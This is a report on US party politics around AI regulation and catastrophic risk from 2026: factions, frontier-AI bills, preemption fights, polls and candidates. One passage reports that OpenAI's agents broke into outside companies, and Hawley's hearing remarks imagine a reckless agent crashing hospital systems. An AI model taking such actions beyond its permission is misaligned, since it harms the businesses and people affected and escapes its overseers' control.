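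The ads run by the best-funded AI groups may be the best available evidence of how much AI weighs in votes. Public First wants stronger AI safeguards, and its main rival, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation. According to Curi, their affiliated super PACs spent over $50 million in nearly 50 races on TV and digital ads that largely avoided AI. Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid an unpopular subject, but Public First mostly avoided it too, despite having an interest in showing that AI safety wins votes.

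## The Democratic Party: rival programs and no common one

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 without an agreed position on AI. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (August 2026) reported that they had offered only one-off proposals, mostly from the party's left, and that these hadn't caught on with other Democrats in Congress. The landslide didn't settle the party's position, because very different kinds of Democrats won. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), a party insider said "There is no plan" and described "various tribes warring in the dark."

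### The factions

Irwin and colleagues distinguish four groups among elected Democrats. Gage describes another, the AI populists, who work mainly through campaign organizations. Some politicians belong to more than one group.

| Faction | What it wants | Prominent figures | Whom it answers to | Place of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressives | Moratoriums, worker protection | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | The party's left, many unions | Central for Sanders, secondary for most others |
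| Business-friendly moderates | Growth with conditions attached | Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu | Employers, donors, swing voters | Secondary |
| Disclosure and child safety first | Rules that most lawmakers already accept | No clear leader | Parents, cautious colleagues | Secondary in disclosure rules, absent from child safety |
| Audits and chip controls | Outside checks on frontier AI, fewer chip exports to rivals | Lori Trahan, Adam Schiff, Don Beyer | AI safety groups and researchers | Central |
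| Populists | Less power and political influence for AI companies | Elizabeth Warren, the group Tomorrow Together | Teachers' unions, tech workers, party donors | Secondary or absent |

Sanders has gone furthest on AI risk. In September he unveiled a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has focused more on protecting workers, and in August he and Representative Sara Jacobs of California proposed a tax program to do so. Most progressives' emphasis is closer to Casar's than to Sanders's.

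Moderates tend to offer milder versions of progressive ideas. Progressives want a moratorium on data centers, while moderates prefer community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises a town jobs or payments in return for its consent. Moderates would slow the development of advanced AI but not ban it. Some start from the view that Democrats should embrace AI to beat China and win data center jobs, an argument described in Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025).

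Democrats seen as friendly to the industry can still want to prevent catastrophe. In January, advocacy groups complained that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu and Gottheimer, had deep ties to large technology companies, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). In July, Lieu introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies. He said the law was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm," according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

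The Democrats who would start with disclosure and child safety are choosing measures that can pass. They would extend the routine disclosure rules of California and New York nationwide and limit addictive features aimed at children. Schiff's bill on children's chatbots, the SAFE KIDS Act, had the support of John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, when the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) announced it in June. Such a bill does not address loss of control, and disclosure laws address AI risk mostly by requiring companies to publish their plans.

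Supporters of audits have the most detailed demands. On September 16 a coalition sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The coalition described "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and set out three minimum requirements for a federal law: binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signers included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports and Common Cause, as well as the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Other members of Congress have addressed narrower parts of the subject. A bill announced by the Office of Rep. Whitesides in August would have federal evaluators track how far AI systems can develop their successors.

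According to Gage, populists think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. They want to make it politically damaging to take the industry's money, and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. Warren fits this description, although she was working on the power of technology companies long before she worked on AI. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) reported that in May she proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, and that she has investigated how data centers affect electricity bills. A populist can support audits as a check on companies without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

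The faction that cares most about AI risk has expert support and some large donors but no mass membership. Unions and the party's left have far more members and mostly ask for other things. If parties take up what their organized groups insist on, as Bawn and colleagues argue, Democrats are more likely to adopt worker protections than model audits.

### Three bills on frontier AI

The audit faction is also divided over what to propose. By December 4, Democrats had three serious bills on frontier AI in circulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

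| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
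| Most distinctive feature | Companies must report near misses | A licensing system | Limits on the pace of development |

Trahan's bill leaves the most to outside auditors. They would have access inside the largest companies, and the government could order changes to a model or pause it if its developer did not adequately address catastrophic risk. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, covers catastrophic risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But the revised bill sets no binding standards, so it does not meet the first demand in the coalition's letter.

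Schiff's bill would make companies get permission before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years and doubted that everyone in Congress had. His bill is probably the easiest of the three to explain to voters, because it fits into one sentence, as Forsberg's nuclear freeze did, and because people already expect the government to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it.

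Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. It would also let CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and maintain specified levels of human oversight. CAISI could use those powers to forbid fully automated AI research, which makes the bill the first to deal directly with recursive self-improvement.

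The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. For those measures to be in force by the 2028 election, Congress would have to pass the bill and Trump would have to sign it by early May 2027. The text was still a discussion draft in early December, so Democrats who campaigned on the law would most likely be describing rules that hadn't taken effect.

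### What a Republican co-sponsor adds and takes away

Even if Democrats stay united, any of these bills needs about six Republican votes to pass the Senate. Overriding a veto would take about 13 Republican votes in the Senate and 32 in the House. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act gives other Republicans some political cover, though it doesn't supply those votes. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy defended the bill in terms a conservative could use, saying it gives companies clear rules and leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

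The FRONTIER Act shows what Democrats may have to concede to win Republican support. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June with two more members from each party. ArcaMax reported that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, an idea for which Trahan had already faced significant pushback. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described opposition from industry, civil society and labor. The July version kept a much narrower limit on state laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

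Co-sponsorship also makes it harder for voters to connect the issue with one party. When a bill has sponsors from both parties, a Democrat can't easily tell voters that Republicans refused to act. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, jointly pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. If the bill had passed, both could have claimed credit.

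Many of the people most worried about AI risk would welcome that result. Gage lists the belief that both parties must own the issue as one of the AI safety faction's principles, and the faction's main campaign network backed candidates from both. Trahan writes about turning an "emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk into law." So the Democrats who say the most about catastrophe are not trying very hard to make it a Democratic issue. Populists do want the parties to fight, but over corporate power.

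Party leaders could still pursue both a law and a contrast with Republicans by bringing a bill with a few Republican sponsors to an early vote and making Trump decide whether to sign it. If he vetoed it, he would restore the contrast that the Republican sponsors had weakened. If he signed it, the bill would become law, which matters more for safety but would probably leave Democrats without a distinctive claim in 2028.

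### What the 2028 hopefuls have said

Most of the likely presidential candidates avoided the subject for as long as they could. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 potential contenders whether they supported Sanders's call for companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control," and only one gave a direct answer (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

Within a day of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, at least 22 elected officials, 19 of them Democrats, had responded with calls for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026). JB Pritzker, the Illinois governor, spoke of "the threat AI poses to humanity." Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of racing blindly to build a "death machine" and called for regulation that would let research continue safely. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district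 includes part of Silicon Valley, proposed a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification.

The record of the five best-known contenders is uneven:

- **Gavin Newsom** has done the most in office. As governor of California he vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later. The day after Coxon resigned, he announced that he had signed two more bills, which he said would strengthen the state's rules on independent assessments and audits of AI models.
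- **Pete Buttigieg** has been the plainest. On *Meet the Press* that Sunday he said that "of course" AI poses a threat to humanity, and he called for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation.
- **Kamala Harris** addressed the danger as vice president. In a speech in London in November 2023, she acknowledged that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then argued that everyday harms, such as a faulty algorithm that costs an older person their health coverage, also deserve to be called existential.
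- **Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez** has stressed economic danger. At a House hearing in November 2025 she warned that a collapse of the AI investment bubble could threaten the economy as the 2008 financial crisis had.
- **Jon Ossoff**, a senator from Georgia, is harder to place. He has talked more about AI in recent months but has not become known for a position on catastrophic risk.

A single week of alarming news produced many of these statements, so a broader count is more informative. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 21 potential Democratic contenders between January 1 and October 15. Technology became the second most common topic in the press releases, after jobs and the economy. The most common technology subjects were data centers and bans on phones in schools. The period includes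 the five weeks after Coxon resigned, but AI risk still doesn't seem to have become these politicians' main technology topic.

The press releases come only from the 16 contenders who hold office, which leaves out Harris and Buttigieg. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that advocates technology regulation, commissioned the research and has an interest in showing that Democrats are taking up its cause. That is a reason to doubt the claims about momentum, but Reset Tech had no obvious motive to make phones in schools look more prominent than AI catastrophe.

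### The contest to write the party's policy

No faction can impose its view, so several groups are competing to give the eventual nominee a ready-made policy. Former officials of the Obama and Biden administrations launched the American Innovation Policy Forum in July to define a center-left position. It planned listening sessions around the country on concerns about AI, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Participants will probably talk mostly about jobs, schools and data centers, since few voters bring up catastrophe unprompted.

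Ten days after the midterms, Tomorrow Together, which had spent money against Republican incumbents, announced a research project on how to talk to voters about AI, with $1.1 million in initial funding. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that the announcement coincided with a party conference in Denver, where the data analyst David Shor said Democrats were watching "the birth of a new political issue." Shor described AI as a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation. That makes regulation a safe position for Democrats, but one they will find hard to claim as their own unless Republican politicians keep opposing what their voters want.

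Democrats at the conference hoped to become the party of "guardrails" on AI. The word is useful to a divided party because each faction can define it differently. To Casar's allies it can mean protection from layoffs, to parents it can mean limits on chatbots, and to Trahan it means audits. A platform could promise guardrails and still contain no binding measure against catastrophe, so the result of the first of the five tests depends on what the word refers to.

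The AI safety side lost a potential leader in Congress when Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act and a target of industry super PACs, was defeated in a House primary. He has kept pushing for a common party position. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, quotes him as saying in September, "Even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs." Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco and will be in the new Congress.

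### Donors, unions and doubters

Democrats who campaign against AI companies risk losing donations, and critics on the left think this risk already explains the leadership's caution. *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* (Heer, 2025) accused party leaders of following the industry's money when voters wanted them to be tough. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) put the AI and crypto industries' combined spending on political influence at more than $520 million, spread across both parties. This spending doesn't prove that donations explain the caution, since a moderate from a district with many technology jobs has other reasons to go easy on the industry.

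Money from companies that favor safety creates a different problem. Anthropic is a main funder of the campaign network that backs AI safety, but in October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. If populists make all AI money a political liability, Democrats who accept Anthropic's help will have trouble presenting audits as a stand against the industry.

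Unions are the groups best placed to make the party act, and their interests are divided. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, leaders of its 65 affiliated unions called for significant regulation of AI. But Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that unions also see opportunities for their members in building data centers. Because required audits wouldn't threaten construction jobs the way a national halt to construction would, unions might accept the audit faction's program more readily than Sanders's moratorium, though neither is their top request.

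Part of the intellectual left doubts that AI is capable enough to be dangerous. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) traces this view to the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, whose 2021 paper compared language models to "stochastic parrots" that string words together without knowing what they mean. The writer Cory Doctorow called AI a "word guessing program," and Kagan-Kans found similar descriptions in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*. Sanders was a rare exception. People who hold this view see warnings of catastrophe as advertising for a product that works less well than its makers pretend.

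By the end of 2026 this skepticism was a poor guide to the danger. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies, which they could do whether or not they understood what they were doing. In November METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, mainly because AI was helping with the research, as Irwin and colleagues report. The skepticism also seems more common among writers than among the party's voters, who worry about AI's risks more than Republicans do.

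Doubt about AI's capabilities can still affect which issues Democratic activists choose. Someone who thinks AI is overrated can sincerely oppose data centers, layoffs and a government bailout. House Democrats drafted a resolution against such a bailout in October. But the same person has no reason to demand a limit on recursive self-improvement. The doubters can therefore join a campaign based on the AI backlash but would be awkward allies in one about AI risk.

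Winning Congress creates another difficulty for Democrats. Irwin and colleagues argue that voters will judge them in 2028 by whether their AI policies have changed daily life, and voters would notice a lower power bill more than a model audit. Trahan seems to share this concern, since she writes that Americans expect Congress "to do more than merely prevent an AI-induced disaster" and then mentions jobs. Technology stocks also fell after the election on fears that Democrats would slow data center construction, so if the economy weakens, Republicans can easily blame Democrats.

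### The argument for running on AI risk

Bill McKibben, a writer and climate activist, made the opposite case four days after Amodei's essay. *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse* (McKibben, 2026) argues that a Democrat could take a "career-defining stance" by building on people's unease about AI and an overheating planet, and by defending what is good about human intelligence. An opinion piece in Common Dreams drew a similar conclusion from Bores's loss, calling it a rallying cry and urging Democrats to put their money and message into the fight over AI policy.

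*'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) argues that party leaders are missing an opportunity, because large majorities in both parties want tougher rules for AI, neither party had claimed the issue, and taking on large corporations should come naturally to Democrats. This is a good argument for campaigning on the AI backlash, but it supports campaigning on AI risk only if voters who are angry at technology companies will also listen to a warning about losing control of AI, and nobody has published a test of that.

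McKibben's version deals with catastrophe directly, but it ties AI risk to climate change. Democratic activists and donors already know how to campaign on climate, so the link would make AI risk familiar to them. It would also give Republicans a reason to treat AI risk as one more environmental cause, even though many of their own voters are worried about AI. The link would therefore help make AI risk a Democratic issue, but it would also make Republican votes for a law harder to find.

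There is also a case for taking up AI risk before a serious incident. Maddie Kriger, Tomorrow Together's chief program officer, said that more and worse AI incidents were possible within a year and that the group wanted to be ready. After such an incident, a party that already had a written bill and a candidate who had warned of the danger would be more believable than one that took up the issue only afterward.

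McKibben wrote about an opportunity for one politician, which may be more realistic than waiting for the whole party to agree. Nearly all the contenders who declined to answer Sanders's question left the same position open, and a small group of intense supporters can matter in a crowded primary. A nominee also strongly influences the platform and decides what goes into the convention speech. Someone who won the nomination while campaigning on AI risk could meet the first two tests before the factions settled their differences.

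## The Republican Party: a president for speed and a base with doubts

Donald Trump will lead the Republican Party until January 2029, while Democrats have no single leader until they choose a nominee. Trump has committed his party to building AI fast and letting companies regulate themselves. Many Republican politicians and voters doubt this approach, and a few talk openly about catastrophe, but nobody else can set the party's position while he is in office.

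### How a president sets a party's reputation

Most people don't follow politics closely and judge a party by its best-known member. A president is in the news every day, can veto bills, and can back a primary challenger against a member of Congress who defies him. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

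A president can also change what his own voters think. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some survey respondents that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward the position they were told he held, especially those who knew little about politics. Few people know much about frontier AI, so a president should be able to change opinions on it fairly easily. Views of OpenAI became much more partisan between 2024 and 2026, and Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans.

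Other politicians can send the opposite signal. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf quotes Joe Allen, an AI critic who works on Steve Bannon's podcast. Allen said that people look to politicians for how to think, and that Republicans who criticize the AI companies show Trump's supporters that it is acceptable to be suspicious too.

### The case for speed

Trump's main reason for favoring speed is China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters the day after Amodei's essay appeared (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, an authoritarian government could end up with the most advanced systems, and the United States would have less leverage to demand limits on them. Babin, a Republican congressman from Texas, argued in an op-ed that keeping the lead depends on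 smart policy, not government control (2026, *Trump sees the China threat*).

Some people who fear a catastrophe accept much of this argument. Mark Beall, who lobbies for AI safeguards at the AI Policy Network, told a House committee in June 2025 that America should outcompete China commercially and militarily. But Beall (2025) also said that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" and might require a treaty. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump played it down, saying he had not wanted to do anything because the United States was ahead, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

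The second reason is growth. Spending on data centers has sped up the economy and raised stock prices, and Trump expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes Vice President JD Vance as believing that AI could raise productivity and wages and create new industries if regulators stay out of the way. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vance named four priorities for the administration, none of which was preventing a catastrophe: American leadership, resistance to excessive regulation, AI free of ideological censorship, and benefits for workers.

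Vance also distrusts the people asking for rules. Two days after Amodei's essay, he said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026)). According to Stokel-Walker, Vance worries that large companies want burdensome rules to shut out smaller competitors. A trillion-dollar company can easily pay for auditors and lawyers that a start-up may not be able to afford. If the government also had to approve each new model, companies that already had approval and good contacts in Washington would have a further advantage.

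This is a serious objection to some kinds of regulation, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. A company can have selfish reasons for wanting a law and still be right about the risk. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as Illinois did with its audit requirement. Vance did not name any companies or explain what they hoped to gain, and he added that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly".

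David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and others in Silicon Valley said that Jacob Coxon had coordinated his public resignation from Anthropic with nonprofits that favor government controls. Coxon said he had acted alone. Republicans see these groups as hostile to the industry, according to Romoser and colleagues, so some will distrust a warning about AI risk because of who is giving it.

The White House Accord put Trump's preference for self-regulation into writing. NPR reports that companies were already taking some of the steps in it, or had promised to. Basu reported that Sacks announced the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

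Trump objects mainly to Congress and the states making the rules for AI, not to all government control of it. Two weeks before the accord, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*. Earlier in the year, his officials had held back several frontier models without a law that told them how.

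### The doubters

Trump also called fears about AI a hoax, but more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America." Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described a "Terminator risk" that AI could become something like an independent species and stop working for people. Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying he had dismissed only the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years.

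The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a middle position. He wanted a "light touch" but told reporters that guardrails on frontier models made sense to him. Kight and colleagues report that he was working with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, to reintroduce a bill Thune shares with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. With Thune backing an AI risk bill, the party's congressional leadership is less consistently opposed to AI regulation than its president is.

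The best-known doubters outside the leadership have quite different reasons. The table's last column is a judgment about how much each talks about catastrophe.

| Who | Position by late 2026 | Main arguments | Emphasis on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, senator from Missouri | Federal testing of advanced AI, liability for harm | Corporate responsibility, children, work | High |
| Steve Bannon, podcast host | Strong regulation, no superintelligence for now | Distrust of technology billionaires | High |
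| Jay Obernolte, representative from California | A national law on frontier AI | One standard instead of many | Medium |
| Religious conservatives | From caution to outright rejection | Humanity's place in creation, children | Varies |
| Ron DeSantis, governor of Florida until January 2027 | State rules for chatbots and data centers | Children, state powers | Low |
| James Uthmeier, Florida attorney general | Legal action against OpenAI | Children, violence linked to chatbots | Low |
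| Marjorie Taylor Greene, who left Congress in January 2026 | Against a ban on state AI laws | State powers | Low |

Hawley has the most developed program. At a hearing on September 30, he argued that AI agents are products, and that a company whose recklessly built agent crashes a hospital's systems should pay for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned a bill that would establish this liability and apply criminal hacking laws to AI companies. His earlier bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control.

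Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel mostly did not take his side. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China, while Ashley Moody asked about fraud and harm to children. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair in January, when Democrats take over the Senate, though his bill with Blumenthal could still advance.

Bannon reaches Trump's voters directly. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public supports it. Allen, who writes about AI from a Christian point of view, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among the "most blasphemous endeavors" possible. Hawley makes a similar case against transhumanism, the hope of using technology to transcend the human body. Not all religious conservatives go that far, and a group of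 ministers who wrote to the White House in 2025 wanted AI development to accelerate "responsibly."

In Florida, DeSantis and Uthmeier have focused on harms that voters can already see. DeSantis has proposed parental controls on chatbots and limits on data centers, and Uthmeier has pursued OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged role in a university shooting. A Republican who followed either man's example would be campaigning on the AI backlash.

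Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran, a representative from Texas, try to combine safety with the president's goals. Obernolte was the lead Republican on the original FRONTIER Act. Moran wrote *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, the Republican counterpart to Trahan's essay, and the title presents safety as part of winning. This message would let a Republican take up AI risk without attacking Trump. Safety groups have tried to help such Republicans. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build conservative support for safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). However, the Republican candidates its network backed mostly lost.

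### The fight over state laws

Republicans have split most clearly over preemption, because it made them vote and not just give interviews.

1. **The House passes a ban, May 2025.** House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed by a single vote. Greene later said that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no.
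2. **The Senate removes it, July 2025.** Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three votes. Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders in protest. Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but it collapsed after Bannon and others contacted her office. Blackburn then helped lead the amendment that removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.
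3. **The defense bill, late 2025.** Republican lawmakers circulated new language to block state laws, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November. They failed to get it into the annual defense bill.
4. **The executive order, December 2025.** Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws. His order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
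5. **Pressure without a law, 2026.** In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

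Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which covers the period since the order, notes that none of these federal moves was a statute. The administration came closest to a victory in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's AI law. In May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. But the original law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the state's retreat is little evidence about the politics of AI risk.

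The 99 to 1 vote makes Republicans look more united against preemption than they were. Beall told Woolf that by one in the morning everyone had realized there weren't enough votes to keep the ban, so its supporters had little reason to vote for it. The only senator who voted to keep it was Thom Tillis of North Carolina. In September 2026 he was among the Republicans who said that the danger from AI was "not a hoax", so a politician can evidently believe in the risk and still not want fifty states regulating it.

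Most of the ban's Republican opponents had reasons other than protecting rules on catastrophic harm. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, feared losing a law her state had just passed to protect children. Greene and the governors talked about state powers. Their victory also protected the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but this was largely a side effect, and the drafters of later versions of preemption took advantage of these opponents' different priorities.

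The ten-year ban covered nearly all state regulation of AI. By June 2026, the Obernolte and Trahan draft proposed a three-year ban (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced that summer, would have stopped states from putting new duties on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and would have left laws protecting minors in place. Each concession removed a reason for conservatives to object, until the main laws left to block were those on AI risk.

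Trahan's November revision reversed that trend, and with Democrats about to run the House, a broad ban is unlikely to pass before 2029. Republican doubters have helped stop a bill their president wants, but they have not yet passed one of their own.

### What Trump's voters want

Most Republican voters tell pollsters they favor rules for AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, nearly eight in ten Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

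But many of these voters trust Trump to do the regulating. In a January poll of 1,005 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that 63 percent had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups in which a majority (57 percent) had confidence, presumably with Trump's government in mind. Six in ten voters overall thought the use of AI was moving too fast, though Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say so.

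A Trump supporter can therefore want strict rules and still be content with the president's approach, trusting him to step in if something goes wrong. This trust explains how large majorities of Republicans can favor regulation that their leader opposes without putting much pressure on him. It might not carry over to his successor.

### Whether Democrats can use AI as a wedge

A wedge issue works when a rival's supporters disagree with their party and care enough to leave it. The first condition already holds for AI in general. Democratic leaders have also given Republicans who disagree with their party a clear alternative, at least in words. Kight and colleagues report that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called in September for slower AI development to avoid a potentially catastrophic outcome.

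The second condition does not seem to hold yet. Most Republicans who opposed a data center in their community still voted for Republicans in November, even though that issue affected them more directly than AI risk does. However, few voters would need to switch. Democrats could have carried Pennsylvania in 2024 if about 1.7 percent of Trump's voters there had switched to Harris.

Republican candidates can also defend themselves by disagreeing with Trump. Republican strategist Jason Roe predicted that politicians who seize on AI would attract voters from outside their party, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), citing *Politico*. His prediction applies to Hawley as much as to any Democrat. A voter who worries about AI and dislikes Democrats' position on immigration would find it much easier to support a Republican like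 Hawley than to change parties.

AI is therefore more useful for dividing Republican politicians than Republican voters. Democrats can make incumbents defend a vote for the ten-year ban, as Tomorrow Together did in its ads. A vote on overriding Trump's veto of a safety bill would put Republicans in the same position on AI risk. Until something like that happens, Democrats will find it easier to win Republican voters with children's safety or electricity bills than with AI risk.

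### Whether the next nominee could reverse course

A nominee can change a party's position quickly. Republican leaders had supported free trade agreements for decades before Trump campaigned against those agreements in 2016, and within two years most of the party was defending his tariffs. But Trump was a political outsider with no record in office to protect. Hubert Humphrey, who ran for president in 1968 while serving as Lyndon Johnson's vice president, waited until the end of September to separate himself from Johnson on the Vietnam War.

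Vance would be in Humphrey's position. He has helped carry out Trump's AI policy, and Stokel-Walker mentions his reported role in returning Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. But because Vance distrusts large companies, he could change course by presenting a strict law as a defense of ordinary people against Silicon Valley. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) calls his skepticism an act but also a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. Voters who share Vance's doubts might not mind whether he is sincere.

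Stokel-Walker's list of leading Republican contenders also includes Marco Rubio and DeSantis. Rubio, the secretary of state, appeared at the administration's AI celebration on September 29 and promoted a government chatbot that could soon handle passport applications. DeSantis has more freedom to break with the White House. But he lost badly to Trump in the 2024 primaries, and a candidate who attacked Trump's record would be asking for votes from people who still admire Trump.

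The accord gives a Republican nominee an easier option. It says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," so a nominee could promise to make the outside audits compulsory and describe that as finishing what Trump started. Putting that promise in the platform could satisfy the first of the five tests, but the other four would be much harder to pass after the party's own president had dismissed the danger for four years. It is quite plausible that Republicans will move toward accepting a law by 2028, but much less likely that they will build a campaign on AI risk.

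## Industry super PACs as a deterrent, and the money against them

Politicians in either party who wanted to campaign on AI risk in 2026 had to consider that a super PAC might spend millions of dollars to defeat them. Investors who dislike regulation can spend heavily against one politician who supports it to discourage the others.

### How deterrence works

An industry super PAC deters politicians by spending heavily to attack one who has done something it dislikes. Others hear about it, and some drop the subject or soften their bills so that the group will leave them alone. The group gets most of its return from these other politicians, because it spends nothing extra to influence them.

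A politician who is deciding whether to speak up can estimate the cost roughly like this:

**Expected cost = added chance of an attack × damage an attack would do**

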